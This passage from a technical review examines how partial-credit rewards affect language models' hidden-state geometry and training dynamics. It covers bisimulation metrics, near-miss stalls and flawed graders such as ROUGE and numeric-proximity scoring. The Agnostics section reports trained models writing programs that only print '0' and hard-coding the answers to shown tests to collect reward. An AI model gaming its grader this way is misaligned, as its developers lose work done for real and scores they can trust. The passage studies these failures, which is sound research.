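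Born and colleagues trained on about a million human choices and tested on 125,710 others. They used three vision models in their original form and after fine-tuning with AligNet. The table shows how often each version matched the human choice, in percent. The fixed transform is fitted to this task but ignores the context:

| Model | Original | Original + context | AligNet | AligNet + fixed transform | AligNet + context |
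|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 53.6 | 65.7 | 57.7 | 59.8 | 68.7 |
| SigLIP | 47.1 | 68.2 | 57.1 | 59.5 | 68.5 |
| ViT | 38.6 | 53.9 | 57.9 | 58.5 | 67.2 |

Before AligNet, ViT had learned from labels, SigLIP from image-text pairs and DINOv2 from images alone. AligNet brought all three to almost the same level and improved ViT most, by 19 points. This is the clearest sign in these results that human similarities can override differences left by earlier training, although the test measures only agreement on triplets, not the whole geometry.

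No model exceeded 60% with fixed similarities. Letting the similarities vary with context added 9 points, which suggests how much a grader loses by using one matrix for every context.

The way Born and colleagues built the dataset probably makes this loss look larger than it is. Participants saw a central picture surrounded by eight others and chose the two most similar to it, rather than picking an odd one out. Born and colleagues turned each trial into triplets of the two chosen pictures and one rejected picture, and used the central picture as the context. The "odd" picture is therefore the one that least resembled the context, and a model that cannot see the context lacks the picture that participants compared the others with. Born and colleagues acknowledge that the conversion assumes the two chosen pictures are also similar to each other, which participants were not asked to judge.

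Their model also addresses only half of Tversky's objection. The matrix A_c is symmetric, so in the model a dog is always as similar to a cart as a cart is to a dog.

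## Graded rewards and the hidden states of language models

A reward combined with a KL penalty implies a soft label, but the model receives only scores for its own answers, not the label itself. Partial credit in a reward may therefore not change representations the way a soft label does. One family of reinforcement learning methods avoids this uncertainty by training the distances between representations directly.

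### Distances defined by reward

An agent in a game or a robot simulator moves through states, choosing an action in each and receiving a reward. The bisimulation metric counts two states as close if they earn similar rewards and lead to states that are themselves close. Castro, Kastner and colleagues (2021), in *MICo*, give the definition as

d(x, y) = maxₐ [ |r(x, a) − r(y, a)| + γ W_d(P(x, a), P(y, a)) ]

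where r(x, a) is the reward for action a in state x, P(x, a) is the distribution over next states, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count less. W_d, the Wasserstein distance, is the smallest average distance between next states that any pairing of the two distributions can achieve. The distance d appears on both sides, but we can start with all distances at zero and apply the formula repeatedly. Each round shrinks the remaining error by at least the factor γ, so the distances settle on a unique solution.

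In a simple example, two states each have one action, which leads from that state back to itself. One state earns 1 per step, the other earns 0.5, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The distance d between them satisfies d = 0.5 + 0.9d, so d = 5. Their total discounted rewards are 10 and 5, which also differ by 5. In general, the metric's distance between two states is at least the difference between their optimal total discounted rewards.

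A third looping state that earns 0 is 10 away from the state that earns 1. If two more states both earn 0.5, but one leads to the state that earns 1 and the other to the state that earns 0, they are 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 apart. Later rewards can thus separate near-misses that receive the same score. When finished answers each receive one score and lead to no further states, only the reward term remains, so the distance between two answers is the difference between their scores.

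To use the metric, developers add a loss that penalises the squared difference between d and the distance between the two representations. Computing d exactly is rarely practical, since the computing time grows with roughly the fifth power of the number of states, and estimates from sampled transitions are generally biased. MICo, a variant by Castro and colleagues, follows the agent's current policy and pairs next states independently instead of searching for the best pairing, so sampled updates converge to the right values. The drawback is that a state can have a nonzero distance from itself. For example, a state that leads with equal probability to the loop earning 1 or the loop earning 0 is 4.5 from itself. Adding MICo to existing agents improved their scores on Atari games and simulated control tasks.

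Tying distance to reward can also damage representations. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) describes representations that collapse when rewards are sparse or nearly constant. If an agent has not yet found any reward, all reward differences are zero, and putting every state at the same point satisfies the formula. Representations can also grow without limit, and the distances they must match change as the policy changes.

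Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, point out another failure. Suppose that in each of two states the policy chooses between two actions, one earning 0 and the other 1, but a different action earns 1 in each state. Versions of the metric that compare average rewards assign these states a distance of zero, although the policy behaves differently in them. Zhang and colleagues instead average the absolute difference in reward over all pairs of actions, which gives a gap of 0.5. But comparing either state with itself also gives a gap of 0.5, so the new term partly measures how much rewards vary within a state.

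### Similar hidden states and similar scores

Ordinary reinforcement learning for language models has no such loss. The reward changes the probabilities of tokens, and any change in the model's representations, usually called hidden states, is a by-product. Two answers to the same prompt start from the same hidden state, so researchers compare the states the model computes while reading finished answers.

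In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) took 100 answers that annotators had preferred and 100 they had rejected. They ran each answer with its prompt through LLaMA3-8B-Instruct and averaged the hidden states over all tokens. Two answers with the same label had more similar states than two with different labels, and this gap widened from layer 6 to layer 30. Among 300 pairs, those with more similar hidden states at layer 30 also had closer scores from a separate reward model.

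These scores cannot have caused the geometry, because the language model was the standard public version and had not yet been trained against that reward model. The developer's earlier training on human preferences may have contributed, but so may pretraining, which already places texts with similar content and style close together.

The design of reward models makes such a correlation likely in any case. The reward model in this test is a language model from the same family as the policy, with a final layer that turns its last hidden state into a score. If that layer is linear, with weights w, the scores of two answers with hidden states h and h′ can differ by at most ‖w‖ · ‖h − h′‖, so answers with similar hidden states must get similar scores. If the policy represents texts in much the same way, its hidden states will predict the scores too. Finding out what the reward adds would require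 measuring the correlation before and after training, preferably with two reward models that disagree.

Huang and colleagues ran the same text through the policy at steps 60, 120, 180 and 240 of reinforcement learning and found clearly different last-layer hidden states. But if training shifts or rotates all hidden states together, each text's state changes while the distances between texts stay the same.

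### Hidden states as part of the training signal

Some recent methods use these similarities. Huang and colleagues feed the policy's current hidden states into the reward model so that its scores can adapt as the policy changes. *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation* (Li, Fu and Guo, 2026) uses the reward model's hidden states to correct its scores. In the paper's example, a reward model gives opposite answers nearly the same score, although its hidden states clearly separate them.

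For each prompt, the policy writes eight answers. The reward model gives answer i a score rᵢ and a last hidden state zᵢ, from which Li and colleagues compute the similarities

Kᵢⱼ = exp(−‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

where σ is the median distance within the group. They then replace the vector of scores r with

r̃ = (I + λL)⁻¹ r

where L = D − K, D is the diagonal matrix with the row sums of K, and λ sets the amount of smoothing. Suppose two answers have almost identical hidden states and scores of 0.8 and 0.4, while a third answer is far from both. With λ = 1, the two scores become 0.67 and 0.53, and the third hardly changes.

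For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 36.3% to 42.9%. Pulling all scores toward the group average gave only 36.4%. Using the policy's hidden states instead of the reward model's helped moderately. When Li and colleagues shuffled which answer had which hidden state, results fell below those of ordinary GRPO on every measure. Which answers the reward model represented as similar therefore affected how well the policy learned. But this information reached the policy only as one number per answer, and a better win rate doesn't show whether the policy's own hidden states moved toward the reward model's.

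*Right Makes Might* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that directly changes the geometry of the policy's hidden states. The model writes several solutions to a maths problem, and a program checks each final answer. An extra loss then makes the correct solutions' last-layer hidden states more similar at the token just before the marker that opens the answer. Their average cosine similarity at that token is already about 0.84, compared with about 0.4 during the reasoning. Some of this similarity would probably occur without any grading, because the same marker comes next in every solution, right or wrong. But Wang and colleagues found that correct solutions resembled each other more than they resembled incorrect ones.

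The extra loss raised average accuracy on eight maths benchmarks by 3.8, 6.2 and 5.4 percentage points for models with 1.7, 4 and 14 billion parameters, respectively. The grader marks answers only as right or wrong, so no wrong answer counts as closer to correct than another. The result shows that shaping the geometry can help a model reason, but the similarities come from a loss that Wang and colleagues wrote by hand, not from partial credit.

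### Before and after reinforcement learning

Where researchers have measured ordinary reinforcement learning, it left the overall geometry almost unchanged. *PRISM* (2026) follows three models with about 8 billion parameters through two stages. The first is mid-training, which continues pretraining on selected maths, code and science texts, and the second is reinforcement learning. At each stage, the models read the same 200 texts of each kind, and CKA compares their hidden states, averaged over tokens, layer by layer. The table gives the lowest CKA in any layer on maths prompts, and the share of 200 separate maths problems solved:

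| Model | CKA across mid-training | CKA across reinforcement learning | Solved before reinforcement learning | Solved after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.3 | 0.63 | 0.9997 | 75.5% | 79.5% |
| LLaMA-3.1 | 0.78 | 0.9996 | 43.1% | 64.6% |
| Nemotron-H | 0.41 | 0.9993 | 61.6% | 83.0% |

LLaMA-3.1 solved 50% more problems after reinforcement learning, but the pattern of similarities between texts did not change noticeably in any layer. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares these patterns, tends to be high even for unrelated representations when there are thousands of units and only 200 texts. However, CKA was low between the model before and after mid-training, which shows that it could have fallen after reinforcement learning too.

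CKA could still fail to detect a rearrangement of near-misses, because the 200 texts differ mainly in topic and those differences dominate the score. Suppose 99% of the variance in the hidden states separates topics and 1% separates different answers to the same question, each spread evenly over the same number of directions. If training replaced only the pattern among the answers with an unrelated one, CKA would be 0.99² / (0.99² + 0.01²), or about 0.9999.

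In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers, using models that had reached similar accuracy on the new task. They measured each model's similarity to the starting model on unrelated Wikipedia paragraphs, counting only pairs of paragraphs that are near neighbours in both networks. Similarity was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning.

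Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on the same maths problems by both methods. The supervised models learned from solutions by a larger model, either with or without its extended "thinking" mode. Huan and colleagues projected the hidden states onto their two main directions of variation and measured how far the centre moved, averaged over layers:

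| Test prompts | Reinforcement learning | Supervised, thinking | Supervised, no thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| maths | 8.5 | 19.2 | 21.4 |
| other reasoning | 3.5 | 6.7 | 10.9 |
| not reasoning | 36.9 | 38.2 | 113.7 |

Reinforcement learning moved the centre least in every row, but on prompts that need little reasoning it hardly differed from supervised training with thinking. Movement of the centre is also weaker evidence about geometry than the neighbour measure, because all texts can move together.

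The difference between the methods may have little to do with the rewards themselves. A model trained by reinforcement learning learns from its own answers, whereas both supervised comparisons used answers written by other models, which differ in style as well as content. In a small experiment with images of digits and clothing, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a supervised student on the outputs of a network that had learned by reinforcement. The student matched its teacher, within noise, on both the new task and the old one. They conclude that the final distribution over answers matters more than the training method used to reach it. If this also holds for hidden states, a reward and a soft label with the same target distribution should produce similar geometry.

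Supervised fine-tuning mainly changes the last layers. Across the four models and several tasks in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026), CKA with the pretrained model drops most in about the last tenth of the network, to between 0.7 and 0.9. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a negligible shift in 35 of a model's 40 layers. For reinforcement learning, the CKA values in *PRISM* are so close to 1 in every layer that none stands out.

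*PRISM* also reports that reinforcement learning changed only about 5% of the weights by more than 1%. Shenfeld and colleagues found similar sparsity in their own runs and traced it to a low-precision number format that rounds small updates away. With higher precision, the sparsity disappeared and performance was the same. The sparsity in *PRISM* therefore need not mean that the reward acts on a small, specialised part of the network.

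The maths rewards in these comparisons checked whether the final answer was correct. Small changes in hidden states under a pass/fail reward are weak evidence about the effects of partial credit, which might rearrange how the answers are represented even if the overall change is no larger.

### Changing the grades

Evidence on the grades themselves comes from theory and from other kinds of models. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) analyses a model that learns to find a path through a network of connected points using Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of each possible step. If only reaching the goal earns a reward, training can settle into a state where, for a given goal, the logits for all steps other than the goal itself are the same whatever the model's current position. With a finer reward, given for each step, the logits come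 to reflect which points are connected. The proof does not cover hidden states, and language models usually learn by other methods.

In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) changed the reward of a small recurrent network and examined its hidden state. In one task, the network and a random process add 0s and 1s to a sequence, with the order of their turns chosen at random. The network earns a reward of 1 if the final sequence has an even number of 1s. In the graded version, it also receives a reward at each step based on the change in its chance of success under perfect play. This kind of bonus does not change the best strategy.

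Allchin then trained a linear classifier to read the hidden state of the task (here, whether the count is even or odd) from the network's vector. The table shows by how much its accuracy exceeded that of always guessing the most common state. The two versions of the sparse reward differ in whether early steps get less credit for the final result:

| Task | Sparse, equal credit | Sparse, less credit for early steps | Graded |
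|---|---|---|---|
| even or odd | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| remainder after division by 3 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.35 |

The graded reward made the state easier to read in the first task, but in the second it barely improved on the better sparse version. Each figure averages five runs, and the sparse results varied widely. The graded reward also arrives at every step and is computed from the same state the classifier looks for. It rewards progress rather than near-misses. A state that is easy to read is also not necessarily close to any particular other state.

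*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) bears more directly on near-misses. It compares two versions of a robot model built on the language model Llama-2. One treats each movement as a choice among separate tokens, so every wrong token is equally wrong. The other predicts a number, and its loss grows with the distance from the correct value. When both versions saw the same images, the cosine similarity between their average activations was at least 0.98 in layers 16 to 28, but only 0.92 to 0.94 in the last layer. Versions with the distance-based loss that had trained on different sets of tasks were more alike in that layer, at 0.97 to 0.99. The last layer therefore differed more between losses than between task sets. But both versions learned from demonstrations rather than rewards, and they had different output layers, which could explain much of the difference. Comparing average activations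 also does not show whether the representations of similar movements moved closer together.

### A test with permuted near-misses

None of these language-model studies changes only which wrong answers earn partial credit and then measures the distances between answers. Such an experiment is feasible with existing methods. A model could read short descriptions of beavers, otters, cars and trucks that do not name them, and reply with one of the four words. Two graders would both give 1 for the correct word, 0.5 for one wrong word and 0 for the other two:

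| Grader | First pair with half credit | Second pair with half credit |
|---|---|---|
| A | beaver and truck | otter and car |
| B | beaver and car | otter and truck |

Both pairings are deliberately unnatural. If one grader paired beavers with otters, the starting model would confuse the two more often and receive more partial credit, so the two runs would differ in average reward as well as in the grader's notion of closeness. The starting model should also confuse A's pairs about as often as B's. A real experiment would need more words, several random pairings and repeated runs.

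The KL penalty has to be large enough for near-misses to keep non-negligible probability in the target distribution. A β of 0.25 would be large enough, but at 0.01 any effect on the hidden states would have to come from the course of training rather than from the target distribution.

The experimenter would run the same held-out descriptions through the model before and after training, record the hidden states in every layer just before the reply, and average them for each correct word. The texts are fixed because policies that write different reasoning would have different hidden states for that reason alone. For each model, let g be the average distance within A's pairs minus the average distance within B's pairs. If the grader shapes the hidden states, g should be lower after training with A than with B. Resemblances between the descriptions affect both models equally, so they cancel out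 in this comparison.

A third model could be trained with supervised learning on the target distribution implied by grader A and the starting model. If its hidden states follow the pairing but the reward-trained model's do not, the obstacle is learning from sampled scores. If neither model's hidden states change but their errors do, the partial credit has changed the models' outputs without changing how they represent the answers.

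For the held-out task, the experimenter would freeze both reward-trained models and fit a new linear classifier to each model's hidden states for a few descriptions in another language. The classifier would have to separate beavers and trucks from otters and cars, a grouping that keeps A's pairs together and splits B's. If it needed fewer examples with the model trained by A, and a classifier for B's grouping needed fewer with the model trained by B, the grader's notion of closeness would have carried over to a task the grader never scored. Repeating the test on earlier layers would show how deep into the network the change reaches.

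## When partial credit stalls training on near-misses

Both graders in that test give partial credit, which developers usually choose so that a model has something to learn from before it can produce a right answer. But a grader can rank every answer correctly and still slow or stop training. The model may keep producing a near-miss and rarely generate anything better.

### Why it helps to rank failures

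If every answer GRPO samples for a prompt scores zero, none is better than average, so the model does not change. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and samples answers in groups of 32. About 97% of these groups contain no right answer, so the model learns nothing from them with a pass/fail grader. Partial credit ranks the failures, so the model can learn from most groups.

The problem gets worse as tasks get longer. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) analyses a task with n steps, each of which succeeds with probability p once the steps it depends on are done. With a pass/fail reward, the signal-to-noise ratio of the training update shrinks in proportion to p^(n/2). If the reward is the fraction of steps completed, the ratio shrinks only as 1/√n, under some conditions on how the steps depend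 on each other. For 20 steps that each succeed half the time, p^(n/2) is about 0.001 and 1/√n is about 0.22.

Shen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *BOW*, make the same argument about next-word prediction. Unlike a binary reward, a soft reward can show which of two wrong guesses came closer. They add that a soft reward does not guarantee better results in every setting.

In their binary version, the model reasons about a passage and names one word, which earns 1 if its first token is right and 0 otherwise. In the soft version, the model describes what the next word could be. A second, frozen language model reads only this description, and the reward is the probability it gives to the real next word. A description that narrows the choice to drinks therefore earns something when the word is "water". The table gives average accuracy on ten reasoning benchmarks, in percent:

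| Model | Before training | Binary reward | Soft reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 69.7 | 66.4 | 69.7 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B-Instruct | 67.1 | 61.5 | 68.2 |

The soft reward did better than the binary reward on 19 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark. Most of this lead came from binary training making the models worse, and the soft reward itself improved them little. The two rewards also score different things, a single word in one case and a whole description in the other, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of partial credit.

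### A common near-miss outgrows a rare right answer

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, examine what happens after the model has found something that earns partial credit. They analyse a model with one prompt and a fixed list of possible answers. Each answer y has a fixed feature vector φ(y), and its logit ℓ(y) is the dot product of φ(y) with the weights. Training follows the exact gradient of the expected reward in very small steps. The logits then change at the rate

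dℓ(y)/dt = π(y) A(y) ‖φ(y)‖² + Σ π(y′) A(y′) φ(y′)·φ(y)

where the sum runs over all other answers y′. Here π(y) is the answer's current probability, and A(y) is its advantage, which is its reward minus the policy's current average reward.

If all feature vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, only π(y)A(y) remains. The logit of a rare answer then rises slowly however good the answer is, because its small probability multiplies its advantage. In the earlier example, a model shown a photograph of an otter gave otter, beaver and truck probabilities of 0.01, 0.30 and 0.69. Half credit for beaver made the beaver logit rise twelve times as fast as the otter logit at first.

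If we follow the equation further, beaver's probability rises to about 99% while otter's falls to about 0.4%. Otter takes more than 600 of the equation's time units to reach a probability of one half, compared with about 70 under a pass/fail grader. Without a KL penalty, both graders have the same optimum, so the difference comes entirely from the path training takes.

The model is slow to escape the near-miss because both updates have become tiny. Suppose otter has a small probability ε, beaver has the rest, and otter's reward is higher by Δ. The log-odds of otter over beaver then grow at the rate 2Δε(1 − ε). With half credit for "beaver", otter takes about 108 units of time to rise from 1% to one half, and about 1,013 units from 0.1%. More partial credit makes this slower, so if "beaver" earns 0.8 instead of 0.5, the 108 units become about 270. These times do not carry over directly to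 GRPO, which divides each advantage by the spread of scores in its group and so gives rare successes larger updates.

The main theorem of Shang and colleagues compares a grader that gives the near-miss a mediocre reward with one that gives it the lowest reward on the scale. The time until the average reward comes close to the maximum is at least proportional to π₀^(−14/13) with the mediocre reward and at most proportional to 1/π₀ with the lowest reward, where π₀ is the initial probability of the right answer. The gap between the two times grows without limit as π₀ approaches zero.

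The theorem applies only to models that start with at least 88% of their probability on the near-miss. The ratio between its two bounds also grows slowly, increasing only about threefold when the right answer becomes a million times rarer, although the real delay can be longer than the proven minimum.

Shang and colleagues illustrate the effect with rewards of 1 for the best answer, 0.8 for the near-miss and −1 for everything else. The policy first put almost all its probability on the near-miss and stalled there. When they changed the near-miss's reward to −1, the policy moved straight to the best answer. The less likely the best answer was at the start, the longer training stalled on the near-miss. Results were similar when they estimated gradients from sampled answers instead of computing them exactly.

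A developer who looked only at the first batches of training could easily choose the slower grader. Scores vary more at first when the near-miss earns mediocre credit, and more variation usually means faster learning. But the variation collapses once almost every answer the model produces is the same near-miss.

### Near-misses that share features with the right answer

So far, we have assumed that the features for the right answer and the near-miss don't overlap. If they do, the second term of the equation matters too. In the otter example, let c be the dot product of the otter and beaver features, where both vectors have length 1 and the truck feature is at right angles to both. The otter logit then initially changes at a rate of 0.0084 + 0.102c. If c = 0.5, it rises seven times as fast as it would without overlap, because each update toward "beaver" also raises "otter", but if c = −0.5,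 the otter logit falls.

Shang and colleagues prove that a near-miss delays training even more when its features point away from those of the right answer than when they are at right angles to them. From some starting points, the average reward never exceeds the credit for the near-miss, although some choices of weights would bring the probability of the right answer as close to 1 as desired.

A near-miss whose features overlap with the right answer's need not hinder training. The proof shows that the right answer's probability never falls during training if the right answer has the longer feature vector and the dot product of the two vectors lies between their squared lengths. Once the average reward exceeds the credit for the near-miss, the near-miss has a negative advantage, and the overlap pushes the right answer's logit down. Under the conditions of the proof, the right answer's own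 advantage is large enough to overcome this.

If the near-miss and the right answer overlap very heavily, partial credit can even be necessary. When a grader gives the near-miss the lowest reward, training also makes the right answer less likely, and the policy never comes close to the maximum reward.

In simulations with the same rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, the best answer started at 5% and the near-miss at 50%. Shang and colleagues varied only the angle between the two answers' feature vectors. At 45 degrees the policy went on to the best answer, at 90 degrees it stalled on the near-miss, and at 135 degrees it stalled there for longer.

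The grader's notion of closeness therefore works best where the model already has a similar one. Half credit for calling an otter a beaver is fairly safe if the model represents the two animals with similar features, as networks trained on photographs tend to do. Half credit for calling an otter a truck is riskier, since progress toward "truck" is unlikely to bring the model nearer to "otter". In this theory, the representations a model starts with determine whether partial credit helps it learn, whereas earlier sections covered whether a grader changes the model's representations.

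The theory assumes that features stay fixed, though training a language model can change them. This may be a reasonable simplification for reinforcement learning, since *PRISM* found almost no change in the overall geometry of hidden states. But nobody has yet tested the role of feature overlap in a language model.

### Half credit for one of two constraints

Shang and colleagues did test, in language models, the effect of a near-miss that starts out much more common than the right answer. They took 4,000 ordinary prompts and added the same two constraints to each, such as starting the response with a verb. They then trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO and no KL penalty, using one of two rewards. The first gave 0.5 for each constraint the response satisfied. The second gave 1 for satisfying both and 0 otherwise.

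When the model initially satisfied one constraint much more often than the other, half credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach it both. When the two constraints were about equally easy at the start, both rewards tended to work well. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and OLMo-2-1B-Instruct showed the same pattern.

For some other pairs with very unequal starting rates, however, the model learned both constraints at a similar pace under half credit. With one of these pairs, it learned neither under the all-or-nothing reward. Shang and colleagues selected pairs that showed representative behaviour, so the experiment does not measure how often half credit causes a stall.

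The all-or-nothing reward was also unreliable in settings where it helped. In the main setting, it taught both constraints in only about half of the runs and neither in the rest. The outcome depended on whether the model produced enough fully correct responses early on. If one response in 1,000 satisfies both constraints, a group of 96 responses, the size used here, contains a success only 9% of the time. A developer may therefore have to choose between a reward that teaches half of the task and one that teaches either all of it or nothing.

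### Programs that print "0"

A small amount of credit can be enough to cause trouble. Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostics*, trained Qwen 3 4B to solve competitive programming problems in Lua, a language with comparatively little public code. A program earned 1 if it passed all the tests. In two extra runs, a program that finished without an error but gave wrong output earned 0.2. The table gives the percentage of programs that passed all tests on two sets of problems:

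| Reward | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces (held out) |
|---|---|---|
| pass/fail | 23.00 | 24.76 |
| 0.2 for running, first run | 18.57 | 13.33 |
| 0.2 for running, second run | 20.16 | 15.62 |

The difference on LiveCodeBench could be chance, since other pass/fail runs, some with different settings, scored between 19.4 and 22.0 there. The gap of 9 to 11 points on the Codeforces problems is much clearer, although it is based on a single pass/fail run and 105 problems.

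During training, the partial reward rose faster than the full reward. The models often announced a "draft" answer and then wrote a program that ignored the problem, such as one that only printed a fixed string like "0".

This was attractive because a program that prints "0" runs without errors and so earns 0.2 almost every time, while a serious attempt can earn less on average. Suppose a serious attempt is right 10% of the time, crashes 60% of the time and otherwise gives wrong output. Its average reward is 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.16. With these rewards, a serious attempt earns more on average than printing "0" only if its chance of being right is more than a quarter of its chance of crashing. Weak programmers in an unfamiliar language may well fall short of that.

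The ranking was defensible, because a program that runs is usually closer to a solution than one that crashes. But the grader treated a program that printed a fixed string and a program with one small bug as equally near misses, and the first was far easier to produce. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues also tried giving credit for passing only the tests shown in the problem statement. The models learned to hard-code the answers to those tests, so the researchers returned to pass/fail rewards.

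### Rewards that keep the best answer best

One compromise is to start training with partial rewards and then switch to pass/fail. Shang and colleagues cite work by Sun and colleagues in which this gave better results than pass/fail rewards throughout, for models that almost never produced a fully correct answer at the start.

Potential-based shaping, which Fu and colleagues trace to Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), adds rewards for progress without changing which solutions are best. A function Φ(s), the potential, estimates how far a partial solution s has come. A step from s to s′ earns

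r(s′) + Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where r is the original pass/fail reward. Over a complete solution, all the potentials cancel except the first and the last. If the potential after the last step is always zero, the totals of all solutions to a problem shift by the same constant, and their order stays the same. A solution that gets halfway and then fails earns 0.5 along the way and loses it again at the end.

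This makes the method safe but limits its use. Ordinary GRPO gives each answer a single score and subtracts the group average, so a constant shift has no effect. Shaping can help only if the training method credits individual steps. Allchin's experiments with small recurrent networks did this, and their bonus for progress was a form of shaping.

Progressive point matching, which Fu and colleagues propose, lets failed solutions keep their credit. It divides one reference solution per problem into reasoning points, such as intermediate results, with the final answer as the last point. A partial solution's progress is the number of points it has reached, and each segment of the model's solution earns credit equal to the increase in that number.

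Counting only the points a solution reaches directly could rank solutions wrongly. If the reference has four points, a failed attempt might reach the first three and earn 3, while a correct solution by another route might match only the final answer and earn 1. Fu and colleagues therefore also count a point as reached once the solution has reached every point that depends on it. All the points lead to the final answer, so a correct solution always earns 4 and a failed one always earns less.

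They prove that this reward and the pass/fail reward have the same optimal policies, provided that some policy reaches the right answer with certainty. Without that condition, the two rewards can have different optimal policies. Suppose a model can reliably reach three of the four points, but can reach the answer only through a risky approach that succeeds half the time and otherwise earns nothing. The reliable approach earns 3 on average and the risky one earns 2, so this reward favors the approach that never reaches the answer. The proof also covers only the end point of training. During training, a failed solution with three points is still a near-miss with high credit, and the model could stall on it as Shang and colleagues describe.

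Fu and colleagues tested the method with Qwen3-1.7B on synthetic maths problems, in which a longer chain of relationships connects the given quantities to the answer as difficulty rises. A Gemini model judged which points each solution had reached. The table gives the percentage of problems solved after equal amounts of training:

| Reward | Chain of 8 | Chain of 16 | Chain of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
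| no training | 13.4 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| pass/fail | 68.4 | 8.4 | 9.1 |
| points, one score per solution | 75.8 | 33.4 | 8.9 |
| points, one score per segment | 65.2 | 41.5 | 19.1 |

Partial credit made little difference on the short chains, where the model soon found right answers without it. On chains of 16 it was essential. On the longest chains, it helped only when each of four segments received its own score. A single score for the whole solution did no better than pass/fail, probably because it rewards the unproductive parts of a solution as much as the productive ones.

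On competition maths, success fell from 56.0% with pass/fail GRPO to 53.5% on the AIME 2025 problems, but rose from 35.4% to 37.9% on the HMMT 2025 problems. The guarantee about optimal policies may not apply here, because Fu and colleagues expect it to hold when the model has ample room to finish its reasoning, and their maths experiments used tighter limits.

Unexpectedly, a shorter limit during training led to better results on problems that the starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, had failed in all 16 attempts. Fu and colleagues trained the model with a limit of either 4,000 or 8,000 tokens per solution, then tested both versions with 16,000. With 8,000 tokens, the model had learned to guess an answer early and stop, apparently to finish within the limit. With 4,000, it never solved a problem during training, so it could earn rewards only by reaching intermediate points.

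## Graders that misjudge which answers are close

In the examples of stalled training, the grader ranked the answers sensibly, and the problem was how the model learned. Graders can also get the ranking wrong. They may compare wording instead of meaning, give credit for content that an answer lacks, rank answers differently from experts, score an admission of ignorance like a confident mistake, or ignore how much harm an error would do. These errors are systematic, unlike the random ones in scrambled taxonomies. They favour particular kinds of answer, which a model can learn to produce during training.

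### Close in wording or in number

OpenAI offers text-similarity graders such as ROUGE, which counts the words or word sequences that an answer shares with a reference. In its common form, ROUGE-1 is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both texts. Suppose the reference is "The drug is safe for children":

| Answer | Shared words | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| The drug is not safe for children | 6 | 12/13 = 0.92 |
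| Children can take this medicine without risk | 1 | 2/13 = 0.15 |

The answer that contradicts the reference scores six times as high as the correct paraphrase. If the two are equally likely under the starting model, a KL penalty of β = 0.25 makes the false answer 22 times as probable as the paraphrase in the target distribution. Counting pairs of adjacent words doesn't help, because the false answer then scores 0.73 and the paraphrase 0.

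OpenAI recommends using a judge model when code can't grade answers adequately, and advises developers to check that the grader ranks answers as human experts do. Negated sentences and free paraphrases would be good test cases.

Numbers invite a similar mistake. Jha and Kumar (2026), in *CADENCE*, distilled small language models on maths problems and gave wrong attempts some credit if the final number was close. For a right answer a and a given answer â, the proximity is

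p = 1 / (1 + |â − a| / max(|a|, 1))

A wrong attempt earns 0.10 × p. A right one earns between 0.34 and 0.45, depending on how many of the four attempts at the problem agree. If the right answer is 42, the rewards are:

| Answer | Proximity | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | – | 0.34 to 0.45 |
| 43 | 0.98 | 0.098 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.050 |
| 420 | 0.10 | 0.010 |

The formula scores only the final answer, not the working. If the right answer is 42, a sound solution with a misplaced decimal point can end in 420 and earn almost nothing, while a lucky guess of 43 earns nearly ten times as much. Answering 0 earns half the available partial credit on every problem whose right answer is at least 1, much as the programs that printed "0" earned credit for running. The student had little incentive to do this here, because it already solved about 49% of the problems and a right answer earned far more credit.

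Jha and Kumar introduced the credit because a pass/fail reward gave nothing to about half of the student's attempts, including those that set up the problem correctly and made a mistake in the last step. Over the first 100 training steps, about 12% of the wrong attempts had a proximity above 0.1. Crediting these attempts raised the share with some reward from about 49% to 55% of all attempts, which Jha and Kumar call a modest gain. The 12% is surprisingly low, since any number between −336 and 420 has a proximity above 0.1 when the right answer is 42. Most of the other wrong attempts probably contained no readable final number, perhaps because they reached the limit of 192 tokens.

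Removing the proximity credit lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 69.8% to 66.3%, averaged over five runs. This was the largest loss from removing any single component. A crude notion of closeness can therefore help, at least when the credit is small. But Jha and Kumar did not try giving the same credit to randomly chosen wrong attempts, so the gain may not depend on which numbers counted as close. The method also makes every attempt with a positive reward more likely, rather than comparing its reward with the group average, so it directly trains the student on some wrong solutions. Jha and Kumar expect larger gains from rewards for individual steps, which would also take into account how the student reached its answer.

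### Credit for content that is missing

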